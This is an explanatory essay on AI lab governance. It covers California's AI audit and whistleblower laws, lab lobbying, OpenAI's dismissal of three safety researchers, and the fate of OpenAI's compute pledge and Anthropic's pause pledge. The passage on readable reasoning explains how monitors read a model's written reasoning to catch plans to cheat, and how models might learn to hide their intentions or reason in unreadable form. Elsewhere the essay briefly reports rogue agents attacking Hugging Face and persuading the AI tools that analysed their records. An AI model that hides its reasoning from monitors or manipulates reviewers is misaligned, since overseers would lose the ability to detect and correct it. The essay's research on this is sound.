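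An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission of industry experts, academics and officials to write voluntary safety standards, according to EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*. The version that Newsom signed in September focuses on third-party auditors, and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the two laws as a framework for outside assessment. Because they mainly regulate auditors, their direct cost to a lab is probably small. SB 53 had lost its audit requirement for labs a year earlier.

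The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared that California would create its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that the company still preferred federal rules for independent assessments, but that states should act until Congress did. In July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, had called this approach "reverse federalism", in which states agree on similar rules that Congress can later adopt for the whole country. In 2024, OpenAI had cited the danger of differing state rules when it opposed SB 1047.

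Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI hadn't endorsed some of the bills in the past and had reconsidered because of recent advances in AI. He was less frank about SB 53, which he listed among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". That may describe its position in 2026, but it leaves out the 2025 lobbying. The new endorsement is also of limited value because it came too late to win the bills any votes. Lehane announced it on 9 September, after both bills had passed the legislature and at about the time that Newsom's office said he had signed them, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*.

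In a letter to Newsom the following month, Anthropic asked for outside evaluators with access similar to that of its own risk staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Labs would pay into a state-run fund instead of hiring evaluators directly, and the state could assign an evaluator by lottery or rotation. An evaluator who found a serious danger could tell the attorney general. If the attorney general saw an imminent risk of catastrophic harm, a court could suspend the model's release, its use inside the company or its further development.

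The new proposal partly reverses Anthropic's position from 2024, when the company worried about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm. But Dempsey's original amendments had also made an exception for imminent, catastrophic risks to the public, and the new proposal adds a procedure and independent evidence to that exception. In a letter to Newsom a week earlier, OpenAI also supported embedded auditors and shutdown controls, but it didn't propose letting a government block a model.

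### Political money

Executives and companies can also influence AI law through elections. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's counterpart to SB 53.

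OpenAI's policy staff can truthfully say that Brockman's donations were personal, and Lehane now lists the RAISE Act among the laws that OpenAI has supported. But a legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next AI bill may well give more weight to the campaign against Bores than to a supportive letter. Policy staff are in an awkward position, because they have to persuade legislators that the company welcomes rules while its president pays for advertising against someone who wrote them.

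Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million of company money in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is consistent with Anthropic's public positions, and it also helps elect people who are likely to listen to the company when they write the details of AI laws. Few universities or nonprofits could give as much.

### Joshua Achiam's dissent

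In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the nonprofit Encode, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had co-sponsored SB 53, which Newsom signed less than two weeks before his post. OpenAI also subpoenaed other nonprofits that had criticised it.

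Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing the company at the time. Kwon replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. A company may reasonably ask whether an opponent in court is paying for a campaign against it, but that doesn't obviously explain why OpenAI needed a small group's messages to legislators about a safety bill. Calvin believed that OpenAI was trying to intimidate its critics.

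Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, wrote on X that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He warned that OpenAI must not become a frightening power instead of a virtuous one. In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment and made him its chief futurist. No public evidence connects that change to his post.

So at least one senior employee could criticise the company's conduct towards its political opponents and keep a job there. But he was well known, and his criticism was brief and based on facts Calvin had already made public. If even he thought it might end his career, less established colleagues had good reason to stay quiet. There is no sign that the post changed OpenAI's legal strategy.

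Achiam wasn't a lobbyist, and a lobbyist would have much less room to disagree in public. Legislators need to know that the policy employee they're talking to speaks for the company. She can argue against a position in private, or resign, but she can hardly tell a committee that her employer is wrong and then go back to negotiating for it. A researcher who disagrees in public may lose influence inside the lab, but she can still do her experiments.

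### Expertise and self-interest

The best argument for this work is that company staff know things legislators don't. In his letter, Dempsey pointed out that SB 1047 might accidentally have prevented outsiders from testing a model until someone else had, and that a developer can't describe every test in detail before a training run that lasts for months. Corrections like these make a law work better. A company can also win support for binding rules by agreeing to them, as Anthropic did with SB 53. A policy employee who brings that about may have more effect than an academic who has a better proposal but no company behind it.

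The less favourable reading is that the same staff have a conflict of interest, because they help to write the rules their employer must follow. In his letter, Dempsey also asked the state not to order the deletion of dangerous model weights, because they are expensive to create, and proposed that companies keep a few highly secure copies instead. This would preserve a valuable asset for the companies, but it would protect the public only if the security held. Legislators have few technical experts of their own, so they may find it hard to distinguish requests that serve the company from technical corrections.

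Kimura is right that a rule can serve both the public and the company that proposed it. A lab's requests are easier to judge than its motives, which are hard to observe. Support for a rule that matches the lab's existing practice is weak evidence of public spirit, because the lab has to change little and the rule may burden its rivals. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and OpenAI's call for monitoring are both examples. Anthropic's proposal to let courts suspend models is stronger evidence, because a court could use that power against Anthropic. Giving up the choice of its own evaluator may constrain Anthropic even more, because that would apply every year and not only in an emergency.

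Liability is also a good test, because a company can't treat it as a burden that falls mainly on smaller competitors. In 2024 Anthropic proposed that developers with poor safety plans should share responsibility for catastrophes. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would limit when people could sue developers over disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. The protection would apply if the developer had published safety reports and hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that was only careless might escape liability. OpenAI could argue that the bill would encourage disclosure, but it is hard to see the company's support for it as a sacrifice.

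The timing of a company's endorsement is also informative. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while legislators could still reject it, whereas OpenAI waited until the auditing bills were on Newsom's desk. Another useful sign is whether a company keeps supporting a bill after legislators refuse its amendments. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes another disagreement between the labs, over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. By September, Lehane was listing independent audits in Massachusetts among the measures that OpenAI supported. OpenAI's position on the four-month schedule would reveal more than its support for audits in general.

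The best evidence would be a complete record of what each company requested, including drafts, private briefings and messages to trade associations. A public letter contains only the arguments a company is willing to sign. Dempsey's list of amendments is unusually useful because anyone can compare it with the laws that followed. A similar comparison became possible two years later when Anthropic's federal draft leaked, though the company had not planned to publish it.

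## Three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI: confidentiality and speaking out

When details of a model's design leak, a lab may look for the person responsible, and the search can extend to employees' own phones. OpenAI carried out such a search in September 2026 and then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for raising safety concerns and working closely with outsiders.

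Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe working for several employers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees. Korbak wrote his doctorate on using reinforcement learning to align early language models and worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, returned to OpenAI in 2025 and helped run its work on safety cases. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety research can catch up. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies, 394 of them at OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for pacing.

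### Keeping models' reasoning readable

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. It can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each word, so on a long problem it writes down intermediate results and uses them in later steps. A monitor, usually another model, can read the same text and detect a plan to cheat.

Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper about this, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, before either joined OpenAI. Wang was a co-author, as were senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They argued that written reasoning gives people a rare view of how an AI agent makes decisions, and that developers could easily lose it. If training punishes suspicious-looking reasoning, a model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. Reinforcement learning may also reward shorthand that works for the model but that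 people can't follow. And a new design could let a model reason in what researchers call "neuralese", carrying its intermediate results forward as long lists of numbers without turning them into words.

The paper shows how people at competing labs can work together on safety. They could make their argument without revealing how their labs trained models, because all the labs had models that reasoned in writing. Solving the problem also requires several labs to act. If a design that makes reasoning less readable also makes models better at mathematics or coding, a lab that avoids it alone may fall behind, and its rivals will release models with unreadable reasoning anyway. A common rule would remove that disadvantage, but to check whether the others were obeying it, the labs would have to discuss the designs they most want to keep secret.

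In summer 2026 the question became urgent, because staff at several companies were discussing efforts to build models that reason for longer and write less of their reasoning down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking labs not to build such models. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an internal channel with about two dozen colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal inside OpenAI. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with him.

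### How much METR could see

During the same weeks, OpenAI was arranging for METR to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and its staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice-president in charge of research and safety, wanted to ensure that outsiders couldn't view the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR might not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak the main technical contact for it.

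METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists three investigators: METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Greenblatt, whom METR hired as a contractor. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved insufficient.

METR reports that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, so protecting trade secrets seems to have done the report little harm. The shortage of time probably did more. The investigators had far too many records to read themselves, so they analysed them with AI models similar to the ones under investigation. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis, which he called "very credulous". With a few more weeks, people could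 have checked more of it. Korbak's concern looks justified on this point, and OpenAI could have addressed it without showing METR any model designs.

The arrangement also made Greenblatt an official investigator with permission to see OpenAI's records while he was campaigning for readable models with some of the same employees. Korbak communicated with him through both OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted app. It must have been hard to tell which of these conversations OpenAI had authorised.

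### The leak and the dismissals

On 1 September *The Information* reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the story "confused", but he too worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI announced an internal investigation into the leak.

OpenAI's security team called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see his messages. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.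 It adds that police had arrested a man a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meetings, which might help explain why the company was so anxious about its secrets.

The *Wall Street Journal* soon reported the dismissals. The three stayed silent until 8 October, when they published their letter and gave their own accounts on X. Korbak wrote that a security guard had taken his badge and walked him out. OpenAI replied the next day that there had been a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but gave no details. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) includes the full statement.

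KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds OpenAI's claim that the three researchers had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI and the researchers disagree on most points.

| Point | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information | OpenAI gave no written reasons, and the ones it gave orally were a pretext |
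| The leak about Astra | Investigators suspected that Greenblatt was the source, according to Balesni | None of them leaked anything, and the article damaged their own work. Greenblatt also denies being the source |
| Contact with outsiders | Many researchers work with safety groups without any trouble | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
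| Signal | The company hadn't approved the app, but this wasn't the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice |
| An executive's email | It told Wang that she had accessed the account repeatedly, but later said the access itself wasn't a problem | Wang had asked the company to remove her access. She opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
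| Safety concerns | The company has never dismissed anyone for raising them | Former colleagues are now afraid to raise them |

Neither side disputes that Korbak was the official contact for METR, that the researchers used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, or that Wang could read an executive's email. The researchers' letter recommended that OpenAI admit outside auditors as promised, keep models' reasoning readable and let safety staff talk openly with outside experts, and OpenAI says it agrees with these recommendations.

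OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the breach was serious. The company says it generally keeps individual employment matters private, and there can be good legal reasons for that. But Balesni publicly invited it to write to the three with its specific concerns, which it could have done privately. OpenAI also promises in its statement to be "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, so it must have decided that the three had done something worse.

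Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the letter on pacing, and the company didn't dismiss them for it. Before his dismissal, Korbak had written on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Critical opinions alone were evidently not enough to get someone dismissed, which counts against the simplest version of the researchers' account. Balesni and Korbak also had frequent contact with an outsider who knew a lot about OpenAI's models. The company may have genuinely feared leaks and still have treated known critics more harshly than it would have treated others.

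In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI would have agreed with the letter's recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. He suggests that a better test is whether the company now writes clear rules for working with outside safety groups, which the letter also asks for. Such rules would reduce OpenAI's freedom to decide afterwards that a conversation had gone too far.

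### What binds staff

Lab employees normally sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and it still applies after they leave. A company can also sue under trade-secret law if someone reveals a valuable secret, and prosecutors can bring charges in serious cases. The most immediate threat is usually dismissal, and a dismissed employee can also lose unvested shares.

Rules about outside contact are often less clear. Korbak and his colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation because it had never done anything similar. If so, Korbak had to decide how openly to speak before anyone had told him what he was allowed to say. Anthropic has since given its staff a clearer instruction to share information with METR's embedded evaluators, except in certain categories that include model architectures. That rule keeps important information from METR,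 but employees can follow it without guessing.

A non-disparagement agreement restricts people more than a confidentiality agreement does, because it forbids criticism even when the facts are public. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong one that also forbade them to mention it. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI, said he gave up his shares so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

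The news site Vox revealed the terms that month. Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then dropped the clause and released most former employees from it. A few weeks later, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms, and it released people from those terms.

Confidentiality agreements remained, and in June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that these kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that they gave few details, though this is to be expected of people who feel unable to speak. The signatories also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly concern illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks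 in question.

OpenAI had dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, that April, reportedly over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believes the real reason was a memo to the board in which he criticised the company's security. In its later dispute with Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI again objected to contact with outsiders, and the employees likewise thought it objected to what they had told their superiors.

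### What protects them

California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so the lack of a written explanation was probably legal. But some reasons are illegal, and SB 53 has added to them since January 2026. Under that law, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a danger, or use a contract to prevent the report, if four conditions hold.

- The employee's job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
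- She has reasonable cause to believe what she reports.
- The report concerns a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- She reports it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

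These conditions exclude many people. Contractors do not qualify, and an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not either. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. California's older whistleblower law covers every employee, but only for reports of legal or regulatory violations, so it does not protect someone who reports a danger that is not yet illegal.

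SB 53 makes it easier for a covered employee to win in court. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This could matter to Korbak, who says he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents. If he told his managers about a danger serious enough to meet the law's definition, the law protected those warnings even if it didn't protect his conversations with Greenblatt. OpenAI would then have to show a judge its evidence.

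The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal protection depends on the subject, such as securities fraud or aviation safety. Staff at listed companies like Google's parent, Alphabet, are protected when they report that the company has deceived its shareholders, and OpenAI's staff would gain the same protection if the company went public. A 2016 federal law also lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from May 2025, would cover AI directly, but staff can rely on it only if Congress has since passed it.

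European Union law is broader in some ways. Its whistleblower directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. A worker can also go straight to the authorities, and she can go public if they fail to act in time or if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. But the report must concern a breach of EU law. The directive takes effect through each member state's laws, so it is likely to help someone employed in Dublin or Paris far more than someone in San Francisco.

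Internal channels are the easiest to use. SB 53 requires the largest developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously, to send them monthly updates and to inform their directors every quarter. OpenAI also has a published policy on raising concerns. But anonymity is hard to keep in a small field. If only a handful of people study why a model's reasoning has become harder to read, their managers can easily guess who complained about it. An internal report also goes to people who may already have heard the concern and rejected it. Balesni took his proposal to a board member, and there is no public record of what the board did with it.

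### Three disclosures compared

Suppose a safety researcher learns that her company plans to use a design that hides most of a model's reasoning. She thinks the company's monitors would then miss an agent preparing a serious cyberattack.

She could report this to California's attorney general. SB 53 probably protects her, since monitoring is part of her job and the attorney general is one of the recipients the law lists. The main uncertainty is whether the danger is specific enough. "This model is harder to monitor" might not qualify, but "this agent attacked outside systems in tests, and we can no longer detect it" probably would. If she thinks the company has broken its own safety framework, she has another ground for reporting, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. The attorney general is a safer choice than the Office of Emergency Services, which receives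 companies' incident reports but isn't on the law's list.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, might also need her help, since an employee can tell him things a company hasn't. He opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and will keep working with his office, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

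She could instead send the design to an outside researcher who would understand it better than the attorney general's lawyers, but this is the most dangerous choice for her. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. The company could fire her and perhaps sue her, however good her motives were.

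Bullock's view is reasonable as a general rule, because a company can't recover a secret once it has spread, and courts would find it hard to decide which private groups deserve to hear one. But it leaves a gap when officials lack the expertise to judge a report. The federal testing centre, CAISI, may partly fill that gap, since it employs technical staff and is probably a "federal authority" under SB 53. Otherwise, an employee needs her employer's permission, preferably in writing and with a clear description of what she may share. Balesni says he had authorisation and removed the secrets, and the dispute is over whether that is true. If it is, he broke no rule and needed no whistleblower protection for that conversation.

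Finally, she could tell a newspaper that AI companies are moving too fast and may lose control of their models. Her confidentiality agreement doesn't prevent this, because a general warning reveals no secrets. But Bullock says existing whistleblower law doesn't protect disclosures to the press, and in California the company could probably dismiss her for embarrassing it. She would have a better argument against dismissal if she signed a petition asking the government to act, since California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. In practice, a lab that fires someone for an opinion draws much more attention to that opinion. OpenAI's staff have published quite alarming ones, including Balesni, who wrote while still employed there that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone.

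Public warnings usually contain too little detail for readers to check, and the details that would make them convincing are often confidential. An employee who wants to provide evidence and keep her job has to rely on her managers or on a government that may not understand the evidence.

### Academic freedom and its limits

Professors have different protection. In the United States, academic freedom is still usually based on a statement that university professors and colleges agreed on in 1940. It entitles teachers to full freedom in research and publication, and to freedom from censorship or discipline by their university when they speak as citizens. Under the statement, they should also be accurate and make clear that they aren't speaking for the institution. State universities must also respect the constitutional right to free speech, while protection at a private university depends mostly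 on the professor's contract and the university's rules.

A professor could therefore have written a proposal like Greenblatt's, sent it to every lab and criticised those that ignored it. Her university would have had little reason to inspect her phone. That freedom is especially valuable for arguments that need no secret information, such as the case for a common rule on readable reasoning. But she would have been much less able to do Korbak's work on why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, because it required access to the models.

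A professor given access to OpenAI's internal records also takes on many of an employee's duties. OpenAI would almost certainly make her sign a confidentiality agreement first. If she then published a model design, academic freedom would be a poor defence against a claim that she had broken the contract. Tenure might protect her university post, but OpenAI could end her access immediately. A doctoral student who spends a summer at a lab also signs its agreement, and must still keep to it when she writes her thesis.

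## Two promises under competition: OpenAI's compute pledge and Anthropic's pause pledge

Staff who can't discuss a lab's secrets can still point to its public promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged computing power for safety research, and Anthropic pledged to pause if its protections fell behind its models. Both promises were unusually specific, and both were hard to keep while rivals pressed ahead. Within a year, OpenAI closed the team that was counting on the computing power. Anthropic replaced its pledge with a much more conditional one in February 2026.

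### OpenAI's 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team that would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. Because people can't reliably check the work of such systems, the team planned to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one and use it to do alignment research on a huge scale. It would test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether it could detect them.

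This plan needed a lot of computing power, or compute. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The words "to date" limited the pledge to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. OpenAI didn't say how it would spread that compute over the four years. It dedicated the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so it could arguably count work done outside the new team toward the pledge.

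A short calculation shows how much the fixed date matters. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, which makes the pledge worth 20 units. If the company's total grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years those 20 units are

20% ÷ *g*^*t*

of the total. The table uses a total that doubles every year, which is an illustration and not OpenAI's real growth rate.

| Years after the pledge | Total compute | Share if safety research gets 20 units every year | Share if OpenAI splits the 20 units evenly over four years |
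|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Even on the generous reading, the share falls to 2.5 per cent after three years. If the total tripled every year, it would fall to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could therefore have kept the literal terms of its promise while spending a shrinking share of its compute on the problem.

### What the team received

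Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team never got close to the promised 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told him that it received an ordinary allocation in the company's quarterly budget. Executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

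One of these people said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent a year for four years, or 5 per cent a year. It could even have meant 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

In a later *New Yorker* investigation, cited by Tech Brew, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found that the team got an estimated 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. That is far too little on most readings of the pledge, but it is consistent with OpenAI planning to provide most of the compute in the fourth year. The team lasted ten months, so it never found out whether that was the plan.

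The team had about 25 members when it closed. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but according to one of Kahn's sources, the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

The team's position also depended on company politics. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said it became harder to get compute after that, though another said it had been difficult from the start. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to win an argument about compute, and the published promise evidently didn't give the remaining researchers much influence.

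Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He also urged his former colleagues to change the company's culture (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI then closed the team and moved its members to other research groups.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the compute. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They put more weight on rigorous testing of models in development than on theories about how to make later ones safe. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* adds that OpenAI had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. That may have brought them closer to the people training models, but it doesn't explain what happened to the compute.

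Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. But they all agreed that the team had received far less than 20 per cent, and Leike had complained about compute under his own name. The evidence that OpenAI deprived the team of compute is therefore strong. It is harder to prove that the company broke its promise, because the promise was vague and its four years had barely begun.

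### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a potentially far more expensive promise. The first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections for more dangerous models. The levels were loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build more dangerous models "outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures.

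The policy described how a pause would begin. Staff would test a model for dangerous abilities each time its effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing, had grown fourfold. They would also test every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. Anthropic designed the tests to give warning before a model became dangerous, with a target safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute.

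If a test set off a warning and the next level's protections weren't ready, Anthropic's staff would stop training and study the risk. If the warning had come much too early, they could write new tests and resume training. Otherwise, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put that level's containment measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

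Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. In the announcement, Anthropic said it hoped other labs would adopt similar rules and compete to solve safety problems in a "race to the top".

Under the 2023 text, a model could move to a lower level if defences against its dangers improved, but not because other companies had released equally dangerous models. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies releasing such models didn't make it acceptable for Anthropic to do the same.

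In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic still promised to pause training any model at least as capable as one it couldn't yet secure. But under a footnote, it could now lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause about lowering requirements.

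Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made competitors central to the policy. An appendix lists the situations in which the company still promises to delay.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | Whenever its protections fall behind its models | When it clearly leads and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or when every rival at the same level can make that case and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs |
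| Which models count | Any model close to the next safety level | "Highly capable" ones, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one |
| When it may continue | Once the required protections are in place | Once it can make the case or has matched its rivals, or once it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Whether a careless rival changes the duty | Only in an extreme emergency | Yes |
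| Preparing for the cost | Anthropic will plan its finances to support a pause | No such promise |

The new conditions don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would have no duty to delay in that case, because it wouldn't have a clear lead and its rivals wouldn't all have strong protections. But labs are under the most pressure to cut corners in this kind of race.

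The new policy removed most of Anthropic's duty to pause, and some readers evidently wondered whether it still allowed a pause at all. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

### Why Anthropic changed it

In explaining the new policy, Anthropic (2026) says capability thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but the tests can't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

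Anthropic had also hoped that governments would begin to coordinate protections by the time models became more dangerous, but governments had moved slowly, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness. Some protections that later models might need could be impossible for one company to provide alone. RAND's highest security level, for instance, would probably require help from national security agencies.

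Anthropic mainly argues that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Semafor also reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

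Anthropic considered keeping the old promise in name by defining the later safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. The company deserves some credit for that decision, because outsiders can compare the two texts and see what it gave up. The original policy had also done some good. It pushed Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Such frameworks later became a foundation for laws, including California's SB 53, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

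The 2023 footnote is still a good reply to the argument about competition. Suppose four labs are building equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully claim that stopping alone would reduce the danger only slightly, because the other three would continue. If all four reason this way, none of them stops, however great the total danger. A promise to pause helps prevent this only if it still applies when a rival is careless.

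Anthropic would answer that only governments or an agreement between labs can solve such a problem, and that its new policy commits it to match rivals who behave well. This argument is persuasive for a small company that nobody is following, but less so for a leading lab, because the labs behind it are racing partly to catch up and would be under less pressure if it paused.

Anthropic also acknowledges that it gave up the pledge before facing the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals went on. Changing a rule in advance is more honest than breaking it in a crisis, but the public will never know whether Anthropic would have kept its word.

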